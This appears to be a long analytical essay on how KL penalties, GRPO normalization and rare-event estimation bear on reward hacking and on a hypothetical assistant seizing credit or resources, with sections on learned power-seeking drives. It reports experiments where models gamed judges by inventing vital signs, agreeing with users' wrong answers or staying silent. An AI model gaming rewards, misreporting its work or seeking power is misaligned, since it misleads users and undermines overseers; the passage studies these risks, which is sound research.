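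The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, which real language models do not perform. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm unrealistic, but they argue that a failure in such a careful form of reasoning is a warning about real systems as they become more careful. The theorem also requires an unprecedented event, and it proves that a high-reward policy exists within the bound but not that training would find it. Whether high reward is harmful depends on the reward. If the reward includes a large payoff for resources, the high-reward policies are the ones that seize them.

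### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues also tested the argument on a real model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a chat between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model without chat training, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy for the teacher. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

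The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. It was too small to matter once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to still matter at that point kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget. They discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

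The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. A silent teacher usually got empty replies, which left room for many more of them in an episode. With 20 nats, the agent established this pattern early and then switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more replies. With 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost its whole budget to move towards silence.

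Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added very little. Similarly, the modified programs in the proof switch once to a simple behaviour, and continuing it adds almost no divergence.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the one from the less optimized teacher. The table shows how often it chose the one from the more optimized teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

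| Comparison | More optimized teacher judged better | More optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

A policy that always does something the reference policy does once in 22,000 episodes has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's KL divergence from the people who wrote the training data was larger than its divergence from the model that imitated them. Their estimate is a plausible guess, since they did not measure how often such conversations occur.

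They then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, whereas they should have become less frequent if divergence per token determined behaviour. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL divergence, not the average per token. An assistant that always seizes credit is 9.21 nats from the reference policy, but over a run of 10,000 tokens this averages less than 0.001 nats per token, which a developer watching only the average could easily mistake for no change.

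The experiment shows that training can amplify a simple behaviour within a small budget, even when the people the reference model imitates would hardly ever behave that way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. It also does not test the effect of a rare, enormous reward, because no reply could earn more than 1 point. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

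### What a clean sample can rule out

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the reference policy n times and count the seizures. If there are none, p is probably below 3/n, because a behaviour with probability 3/n would appear at least once in about 95% of such samples (from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05). Bounding p at one in a billion this way takes three billion runs without a seizure.

The threshold depends on p only through its logarithm, so a much smaller sample still gives a usable one. If 10,000 runs contain no seizure, p is probably below 0.0003, which puts ln(1/p) above 8.1 nats. In the example with β = 0.1 and M = 1,000,000, the threshold weight is then at least 0.81 in a million. If the developer knew that p was one in a billion, the threshold would be 2.07 in a million, or 2.6 times that bound.

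The sample is much less useful if the developer wants seizures to be rare, not just less common than ordinary runs. To limit seizures to one run in 1,000 after seeing 10,000 clean runs, the developer must keep the weight below 0.12 in a million. If p were known to be one in a billion, the weight could go up to 1.38 in a million. For a limit of one run in a million, 10,000 clean runs do not justify any positive weight, because the reference policy might already seize resources more often than that.

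Wu and Hilton note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that when p is far below 1/n, the observed frequency is almost always zero, so a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as one of 10⁻²⁰. The threshold weight differs by only a factor of two between those two probabilities.

Small samples miss real behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

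### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer samples

Importance sampling avoids waiting for rare events. The developer samples runs from an altered model q that seizes resources often, and then corrects for the alteration:

p = average over runs from q of ( π0(run)/q(run) × 1 if the run is a seizure, 0 if not )

Suppose q seizes resources in half its runs, and each of those runs is 500 million times as likely under q as under π0. The average is then 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

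Angell and colleagues built their altered models by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which made harmful answers more likely. To keep the probability ratios from varying too much, they mixed the altered model's predictions with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

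The method requires the model's weights and a reliable way to recognize the behaviour. A program can recognize resource seizures by checking the account balance, which is probably more reliable than the language model that Angell and colleagues used to recognize harmful answers. But they tested single answers, whereas an agent's run may be thousands of tokens long. Small differences between the two models multiply over that length, so a few runs can dominate the average. If q never produces the most likely kind of seizure, the estimate will usually be too low.

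The probability also depends heavily on the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 under the worst paraphrase, which reduced the behaviour's rarity from 26 nats to 6.5. A resource seizure with the same probabilities would have a threshold weight of 2.6 in a million under the first wording and 0.65 in a million under the second. The smallest estimates are uncertain because no brute-force sample could check them. A fixed penalty acts on each prompt separately, so the developer needs p for the prompts where seizures are most likely, rather than an average over prompts, which can be misleading.

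A developer cannot test every prompt that users will write, but can extrapolate from a smaller set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p of a behaviour for each test prompt, takes the ten highest values, and fits a line that predicts the highest p in a larger set. The method assumes that −ln p for the worst prompt falls as a power law in the number of prompts. If seizing resources loses no task reward, the threshold weight is approximately proportional to −ln p, so it falls in the same way. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000, −ln p falls by a sixth with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have a p of about one in 3,000 (−ln p = 8.0).

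Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 2.3 nats, an acceptable error for calculating a threshold. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. Their predictions of how many instructions would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while those of a simpler statistical model were off by a factor of more than 10,000. They caution that answers to synthetic questions may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks, and that the method assumes later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

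Other methods estimate how often a random input triggers a particular output. Wu and Hilton tested several on transformers with one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, and used about 4.3 billion runs to obtain the true probabilities. Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

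A later paper on the same small models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), found that importance sampling often fails to find any input that triggers the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that nine steps with a probability of one in ten give one in a billion. This method often had the smallest errors when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. For the threshold weight, overestimating p is the safer error, since it makes the calculated threshold too low. An estimate of zero is the worst error, because it implies that every weight is safe.

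### Looking where training will go

Making seizures rarer hardly changes the threshold weight, but it makes them much harder to find. If they become a thousand times rarer, the developer needs a thousand times as many ordinary samples to see one. Dandapanthula and colleagues address this problem with a method that chooses which outputs a human expert should check, so that the developer can correct the reward before the final training. The method does not estimate p.

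Their simplified model has one good output and B bad ones. The reference policy produces a bad output with total probability p, divided equally among the B. An automated judge overrates all the bad outputs enough that they dominate under the exponential tilt. Experts label some sampled outputs, and the developer corrects the judge's scores for only those, so any unlabeled bad output keeps its inflated score.

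With B = 100, p = 0.001 and a confidence level of 95%, their theorem gives these figures:

| Source of the labelled outputs | Number of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | up to about 71,000 | at least 12 bad outputs remain uncorrected |
| Envelope sampling | about 1,540 or more | no bad output remains uncorrected |
| Any distribution | up to about 71 | at least 12 bad outputs remain uncorrected |

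Twelve uncorrected outputs can still dominate the policy. If the judge's error is just large enough to give the full set of 100 a total probability of one half, the remaining 12 still have about 11%. If the error is twice as large, they have 99%.

Envelope sampling starts with a trial policy, trained against the uncorrected judge. For each output, it then considers every reward function close to the judge's and takes the highest probability that the output could reach after training on any of them. Rescaling these maximum probabilities to sum to one gives the envelope distribution. For an output with probability s under the trial policy, the maximum is

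s / ( s + (1 − s) exp(−σ/β) )

where σ is the largest amount by which the judge could be underrating that output relative to the others. The formula increases the share of outputs that the trial policy rarely produces, by a factor of up to exp(σ/β) before rescaling. In practice, the developer can sample from the trial policy and keep common outputs less often than rare ones.

The method assumes that the differences between the judge's score and both the true and corrected rewards have limited variance under the trial policy and a limited range over all outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that developers typically cannot verify this assumption. I also consider it doubtful for resource payoffs. In the credit example, the reward overrates a seizure by at least 10 points, while the job score spans only 1 point. A developer who assumed that errors were small compared with the job score would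 rule out this overrating, which is the error that matters most.

### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model scored the notes for completeness. The rubric gave credit for recording vital signs, so a note with invented ones could score well. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and other specific values, and received full marks.

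Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled eight notes in place of expert physicians, and a fourth model used the labels to revise the rubric. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so eight ordinary notes would have about a 12% chance of including at least one such note. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three repetitions.

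| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score rose for both trained models, so it did not reveal the difference. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is 4.7% to 42.2%), but the difference in quality was clearly positive. After 32 updates, both trained models had invented vital signs at a rate of 0.5%, so a short trial would have missed the problem.

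The second experiment used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and the exponential tilt was calculated exactly, so training errors could not affect the result. Before optimization, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing against it at a penalty strength of 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model, a ratio close to the 1/p that the simplified model predicts.

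A simpler method, labeling samples from the trial policy without reweighting them, did about as well in both experiments. In the clinical task, after 64 updates, one of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with four for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary samples. In the trivia task, the method reduced the error rate to 4.8% after 256 labels. A developer worried about resource seizures could therefore start by training a trial policy in a safe test environment and inspecting its runs, without estimating p.

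The reweighting matters when the judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, the trial policy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labeling its samples left the judge's errors on the other three uncorrected. An assistant with several ways to take other teams' credit could similarly use only the highest-reward one in a trial. Blocking that one and repeating the trial should expose the next. Both methods depend on what the trial training finds, so they could miss a seizure that is too rare to be sampled there but still appears in a longer training run.

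## Checking whether training reaches the calculated optimum

The exponential tilt is the best policy for the penalized objective, but training approaches it only through many small updates based on sampled runs. In Song and Zhu's experiments, the model moved less than the tilt implies, as if β were more than three times its nominal value. Training can fall much further short when the behaviour is extremely rare. Some training algorithms also lead to a different policy altogether.

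### Behaviour that training never samples

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each sampled run becomes more or less likely in proportion to its advantage (its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward). A run that isn't sampled has no direct effect on the update, however large its payoff would have been. Seizure initially has a one-in-a-billion chance per run, so ten million sampled runs have only about a 1% chance of including one. Training on that many runs would therefore probably never produce a seizure, even at twice the threshold weight, where the optimal policy seizes resources in all but one run in a billion.

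Calculating the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples would not help much. Suppose one adjustable number sets the log-odds of a seizure. The gradient is then roughly proportional to the current probability of a seizure, so it starts out tiny. With a learning rate of one and a bonus of 4.14 points, which corresponds to twice the threshold, it would take about 150 million updates to make seizures 2.7 times as likely.

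The credit-collecting assistant has much less protection, because its base probability of a seizure is one in 10,000. Its first 10,000 training runs have a 63% chance of including a seizure, and 100,000 runs almost certainly include one. A run with a seizure would have an advantage of about nine points or more, while a perfect job has an advantage of at most one.

A neural network may also be unable to represent the tilt exactly, in which case the best policy it can represent is the π with the smallest KL(π‖π*). This divergence stays small even if π leaves out a large part of the optimum. At the threshold weight, half of the optimal policy's runs are seizures. A policy that reproduces only the ordinary runs or only the seizures has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With β = 0.1, either policy scores only 0.069 points below the maximum, so a limited network could end up with either one.

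*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy gives valid answers 93% of the time and keeps the reference policy's mix of valid answers. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of runs. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective, even though it is much further from the tilt's mix of answers.

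### Limits on each update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a variant of it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can use one batch of runs for several updates. They limit how much a run's probability can profitably change during those updates. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the contribution of one output, before the penalty, as

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio) × A )

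Here A is the advantage, and the ratio is the output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. The clip function keeps the ratio within a fixed range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, raising the probability of an output with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further.

If each batch containing the one-in-a-billion seizure raised its probability by only 20%, training would need about 110 such increases to raise that probability to one half. This would take an expected six billion or so sampled runs, because the policy has to sample the seizure again before each increase.

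In practice, clipping is often a weaker limit. On the first update on each batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until the second. Ackermann and colleagues, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make only one update per batch, which removes the limit. Many implementations also clip each token's ratio separately. Suppose that a seizure takes 100 tokens, each with the same probability, and that the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. Raising every token's probability by 20% would raise the sequence's probability to about 8%.

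### Dividing rewards by their spread

GRPO samples a group of n answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The division limits the effect of an extreme payoff. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the maximum advantage as √(n − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight. A seizure worth $10 billion therefore has nearly the same advantage as one worth $10,000. The other seven runs each approach an advantage of −0.38, whether they did their jobs well or badly, so the policy learns almost nothing about the job from that group.

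Dividing by the spread can also magnify a small reward term. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), if seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets the same advantage as one success among seven failures. The paper gives this advantage as 2.47 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. Suppose the credit-collecting assistant does eight jobs perfectly and has $2 left after one and $1 after each of the others. The job that leaves $2 earns only 0.001 points more, but it gets an advantage of 2.47. Once the assistant has mastered its jobs, leftover credit can therefore determine nearly every update.

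Normalization also changes the policy at which training would settle. Vojnovic and Yun calculate the stationary policy, where GRPO's updates would stop, ignoring clipping. With two possible answers and very large groups, the answer with the higher reward reaches a probability of at least

1/(1 + β²)

This minimum does not depend on how much higher the reward is, or on the base probability as long as it is above zero. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a common training library, the better answer gets at least 99.8% of the probability. With groups of two, the minimum is 1 − β, or 96%.

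If seizing and not seizing are the only two answers and both earn the same task reward, any positive weight on the resource payoff makes seizures dominate GRPO's stationary policy, so the threshold weight is zero. This is partly because GRPO's usual penalty acts like the reversed divergence KL(π0‖π), under which the rarity of seizing gives little protection against it. Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards also reduces the effective penalty strength to βσ, which is very small when nearly all runs earn the same reward. If task scores still vary widely, σ is larger and the penalty is stronger.

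A developer can restore the exponential tilt by correcting the penalty and not dividing by σ. Subtracting the group average then raises the effective β to n/(n − 1) times its nominal value, where n is the group size. For a group of eight, that is a 14% increase.

Trained models can come very close to GRPO's own stationary point when the answers are common. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested a reward with a bonus for diverse answers on a nine-billion-parameter model. With groups of four, normalization lowered the predicted share of the favoured answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and the trained model reached 0.695. With groups of eight, the predicted share was 0.713 and the trained model reached 0.717. A developer should therefore calculate the optimum for the algorithm in use, because the tilt could be a poor guide even after training converges.

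### How training can find a rare act

A long sequence can be extremely rare even when its first few steps are common. In the doubling example, roughly one run in a billion under the reference policy continues 30 times in a row and reaches about a billion units. But about ten of the first 10,000 runs reach at least 1,024 units. If rewarding those runs raises the chance of continuing at each step from 50% to 90%, one run in 24 will continue 30 times in a row, even though training has never sampled the full sequence.

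The early gains must be large enough to start this process. With β = 0.1, always continuing at a given step adds up to 0.069 points to the penalty. Doubling a holding of 1,000 units adds more reward than this only if the weight is above about 70 in a million. With a cap of a billion units, however, the optimal policy accumulates as much as it can once the weight exceeds about two in a billion. Between these two weights, the gains that training samples are too small to lead it to the optimal policy. Normalization can remove this barrier by magnifying the small gains. An act with no partial rewards, such as entering a fixed three-digit code, has no small gains for training to build on.

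Learning the main task can also make a rare act more common. An assistant that learns to use administrative tools for its jobs may try transfers more often. If this raises the probability of a seizure from one in a billion to one in a million, ten million runs will contain about ten seizures. The threshold weight stays the same because the KL penalty is still measured against the original reference policy, but training is now likely to sample the behaviour.

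Ackermann and colleagues provide good evidence that ordinary training can discover ways to exploit a reward without anyone demonstrating them. They trained small models on school mathematics problems, with answers scored by a language model that had access to the correct ones. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it rose to 55.5%. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to raise the judge's scores by adding excessive brackets and invented tags. This is weaker evidence about very rare behaviours, because they did not measure how often the original models used these tricks.

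### Resetting the reference policy

Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one gives the same optimum after k rounds as a penalty of β/k, because each round that converges multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(U/β).

Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence on a one-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. One run used a fixed reference and β = 0.06. The other used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, so the training rewards should have matched after five resets, at step 1,200. They were fairly similar, but the true reward, as measured by a stronger reward model, was significantly higher in the run with resets.

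In a separate comparison with tuned penalties, resets raised the share of summaries that the stronger model preferred to human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1%. Of the three other models tested, resets helped two and made little difference to the third. Lowering β gradually to imitate the resets also helped, but less.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that optimization takes. Long training between resets tends to lead to flat optima, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and they argue that reward models are more accurate there. This may not help much with a resource payoff, because seizing the credit could itself be a flat optimum if many slightly different requests all transfer it. They acknowledge that their approach might favour flat but incorrect optima in general, although they did not observe this. The calculation also assumes that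 every round reaches its optimum, but resets cannot amplify a behaviour that training never samples.

### KL penalties in current training

Developers in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical of training on learned models of human preferences. For reasoning models, Ackermann and colleagues say that recent work, such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, has generally removed it. They list Kimi K2 among the models that still use it, but Lambert reports that Kimi K2's recipe has no penalty. This discrepancy may come from different definitions of the penalty, since some methods penalize only the distance from the previous update's policy.

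Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a KL penalty made prolonged reasoning training more stable, but that as training continued, the penalty could dominate the objective and shrink the updates. The developers therefore reset the reference and the optimizer periodically. They suggest that arguments for dropping the penalty often apply to models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning and refreshes the reference at fixed intervals, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

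All three practices are in use, though these examples don't show how common each one is. Without a penalty, the threshold formula gives zero for a seizure that loses no task reward, so any positive weight makes the highest payoff optimal. Protection then depends on training not finding the behaviour. A moving reference gives some protection within each round but lets the policy drift further over many rounds.

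### Training on heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the training reward is heavy-tailed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on conversations, then trained it with GRPO. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the training reward, or proxy score. They used a stronger reward model, with 1.7 billion parameters, only to evaluate the results.

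To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each standardized proxy score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the order of the scores. At power 8, a score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.004, while a score of 3 grows to 6,561. If the original scores are roughly Gaussian, any power above 2 makes the tail heavy.

They compared KL divergence with Rényi divergences, a family in which order 1 is KL and higher orders penalize large probability ratios more heavily. They tried every whole-number order from 1 to 10, always with β = 1. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, with four responses per prompt and an evaluation on 128 other prompts every ten steps.

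Zhang and colleagues' second experiment was the token-space attack described earlier, in which Qwen3-1.7B learned to exploit a larger reward model. They used orders 1, 2 and 4 and sampled eight responses per prompt. An independent reward model scored the decoded text as a check.

The proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference. The table shows what happened to the evaluator's score.

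| Training reward | Evaluator's score with a KL penalty | Evaluator's score with higher orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores (power 1) | little separation from the proxy score | rose, then levelled off |
| Scores raised to the power 6, 8 or 10 | rose, then collapsed | rose, then levelled off |
| Token-space attack | rose, then declined | rose, then levelled off |

With a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed reward, responses eventually got worse as the proxy score kept rising. With the higher orders, the proxy score and response quality kept rising together over the observed range. In the attack, higher orders also reduced the number of extreme scores, and order 4 reduced it the most.

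The comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of divergence, though. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so β = 1 is a stronger penalty at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. In addition, the evaluator in the attack scored answers without their prompts, so its scores could not reflect whether the answers were relevant.

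Zhang and colleagues also added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores and again found stable results, but they reported only orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL result for comparison. The noise averages zero for every response, so if it is drawn afresh each time a response is scored, the policy cannot exploit it and the optimal policy is unchanged. The check therefore tests whether outliers disturb the updates, not whether a rare action takes over.

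The main experiment could not have found very rare behaviour, because each run generated at most about 48,000 responses. The model also drew each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability was at least 95%. A behaviour that needs a token outside that set cannot appear in training, even if the full reference model gives it a positive probability.

Results with unmodified reward models are more reassuring. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller proxies on its preferences. They then optimized against the proxies by picking the best of several responses or by tilting. True reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as expected for Gaussian rewards, until the amount of preference data limited it. But they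 had only 600 responses per prompt, which would seldom include a kind of response rarer than about 1 in 600, or 6.4 nats.

### Experiments with a small term

In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the whole reward was heavy-tailed. They did not add a small resource payoff to an ordinary task reward or vary a weight to look for a threshold. Their results show that a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimization of a heavy-tailed reward, but none of the experiments described here directly tests how small a separate heavy-tailed term must be to stay harmless.

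Two other experiments had separate reward terms. In one of the mathematics tasks used by Ackermann and colleagues, training without regularization over-optimized the reward for correct formatting at the expense of accuracy. But the formatting reward was not small, since its terms were worth up to three points and correctness only two.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) comes closer, describing language-model agents that collapsed during GRPO training with an added reward for prediction at every step. The added reward was bounded, but it could dominate the normalized advantages, especially in groups where every run failed the main task. The implementation normalized over as many as 200 individual steps instead of four whole runs, which raised the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. Measured advantages reached 5 to 9. A bounded added term can therefore dominate the updates,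 but in this case the cause was normalization rather than a heavy tail.

A direct test could use a behaviour that is only moderately rare. Suppose the reference model takes a harmless stand-in for resources in 1% of runs, taking it yields 1,000 units, and every run receives the same task reward. With β = 0.1, the threshold weight is 0.00046. At half that weight, the exponential tilt predicts that the trained policy will take the stand-in in 9% of runs. For standard GRPO with large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's formula predicts at least 99%.

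## Applying the calculation to a learned power-seeking drive

The calculations so far assume that the reward contains a payoff for resources. A model trained on an ordinary task reward might also come to value power, in the sense that it prefers options that bring more resources or control even when these help with no other goal. The threshold formula can describe such a model's choices only if the model makes them in a particular way.

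### A term in the reward and a drive in the model

When the reward includes εX, the exponential tilt describes the policy that training optimizes toward, whether or not the model wants anything. An assistant that transfers credit out of habit, because runs with transfers scored well, matches the tilt as closely as one that plans to accumulate it.

Suppose instead that the reward has no resource term and that seizing resources doesn't affect the task score. The tilt then leaves the probability of seizing resources at its base value, so a drive for power departs from the optimum. Such a drive could remain because training stopped early, or appear when the model generalizes to situations outside its training. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes external optimization, which concerns the function that training rewards, from internal optimization, which concerns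 whatever function the model has learned to pursue. Thorstad adds that not everyone expects models to pursue any such function.

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has since stressed a similar distinction. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Rewards change a model's behaviour during training, but the trained model does not necessarily try to maximize them.

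The tilt can still describe a model with a learned drive if the model picks its plans by this rule:

probability of a plan ∝ prior(plan) × exp( (V + εX)/τ )

V and X are now what the model itself values. The prior is the probability the model would give each plan before weighing those values, and τ is the difference in value that multiplies the odds of one plan over another by e. The threshold formula holds with τ in place of β and the prior's probability of a seizure in place of p.

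These numbers need not match the ones used in training. The KL penalty compares the model's outputs with the reference policy's only during training. After deployment, no such penalty is subtracted from the value of a plan. Training with β = 0.1 therefore does not set τ to 0.1, and a benign reference policy does not guarantee a benign prior over plans.

The weight at which seizures become likely depends heavily on how the model chooses. Suppose a seizure brings one million units, has a prior probability of one in a billion, and reduces the other things the model values by 0.5 points. For a KL-regularized model with τ = 0.1, seizures reach a probability of one half at a weight of 2.57 millionths. A model that always picks the most valuable plan needs a weight of just over 0.5 millionths, because it ignores the seizure's low prior probability. If the seizure reduced nothing else it values,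 any positive weight would be enough. A model that acts on fixed habits, such as always reserving a spare server, does not compare the values of plans, so the formula does not apply to it.

A developer who puts a resource term in the reward chooses ε and knows how the program calculates X. For a learned drive, the developer knows neither the value of ε nor how X is calculated. The model might value every unit equally, or only the first few. If it values the logarithm of its holdings, the threshold is far higher, as with a logarithmic reward.

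### How reinforcement could make power an end in itself

In 2024 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that AI agents might come to prefer power intrinsically, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have for seeking it. Turner reasoned that people will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably, and that this process will reinforce and generalize whatever behaviour does so. Developers already train agents this way, but how far the reinforced behaviour generalizes is less certain.

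Turner next assumes that many tasks involve seeking power. This is plausible if power includes ordinary resources such as computing time, money and access rights, since a programming agent may need all three. It is much less plausible if power means power taken from other people, which few tasks require. Turner then infers that the AI will complete these tasks by seeking power and that training will repeatedly reinforce it for doing so. That follows if the AI has no easier way to finish the task and the reward does not penalize acquiring power.

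The final premise is the disputed one. Turner gives a "decent chance" that the reinforced circuits, the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, prioritize gaining power for the AI's own sake and not only for the user's benefit. Turner's conclusion is likewise that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

Whether an agent develops an intrinsic preference for resources depends on whether the training reward distinguishes that preference from acquiring resources only when needed. An agent that reserves servers may have learned to do so when a job needs them, or whether or not a job needs them. If every training job needs a server, both habits earn the same reward. If some jobs don't, and idle servers reduce the reward, the unconditional habit earns less. An intrinsic preference is therefore more likely to develop if training didn't penalize holding extra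 resources, which a developer can check.

Commenting on Turner's post, Gwern saw no difference between a learned power-seeking drive and ordinary instrumental power-seeking. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that outside their training distribution they would seek power in ways that did not seem to belong to larger plans. Gwern thought both predictions already looked true, and that a flexible agent would behave this way for good reasons. Buying spare computing power is like buying insurance, which usually goes unused but sometimes pays off. Gwern also argued that at some level every agent has parts that simply act, as muscles do when signaled, but that the resulting movement still serves a purpose.

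Gwern is right that the two predictions cannot separate the hypotheses, since a useful rule of thumb for acquiring resources would satisfy both. But the difference matters for the threshold calculation. Resources held as insurance stop adding value once the agent has enough of them. If a job can use at most $100 of credit, an agent that wants credit only for the job gains nothing from another $9,900, while one that wants credit for its own sake gains from every dollar, so its largest payoff M is all the credit it can reach.

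Turner's argument gives no estimate of how strong the drive would be. The threshold formula shows that a very weak drive could be enough if the model values each additional unit of resources equally and chooses plans by the rule above. Turner's argument gives no reason to think either condition holds.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

The older theorems of Turner and colleagues derive power-seeking differently, by comparing the optimal policies for many possible reward functions. They show that, for most of these functions, states with more options have more POWER, their measure of an agent's average ability to achieve goals. Thorstad argues that these results provide little evidence about how real systems will behave.

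Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often merge, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would in fact pursue power. The third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential risk depends on the third claim, but the theorems mainly show that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Keeping options open would also help an agent that wants to save whales.

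In the theorems, "most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 points and the best states in two rooms at 2 and 1, so it prefers shutdown. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of the best state in either room, the agent prefers that room. Since the rooms contain more states than shutdown does, the agent prefers a room under most rearrangements.

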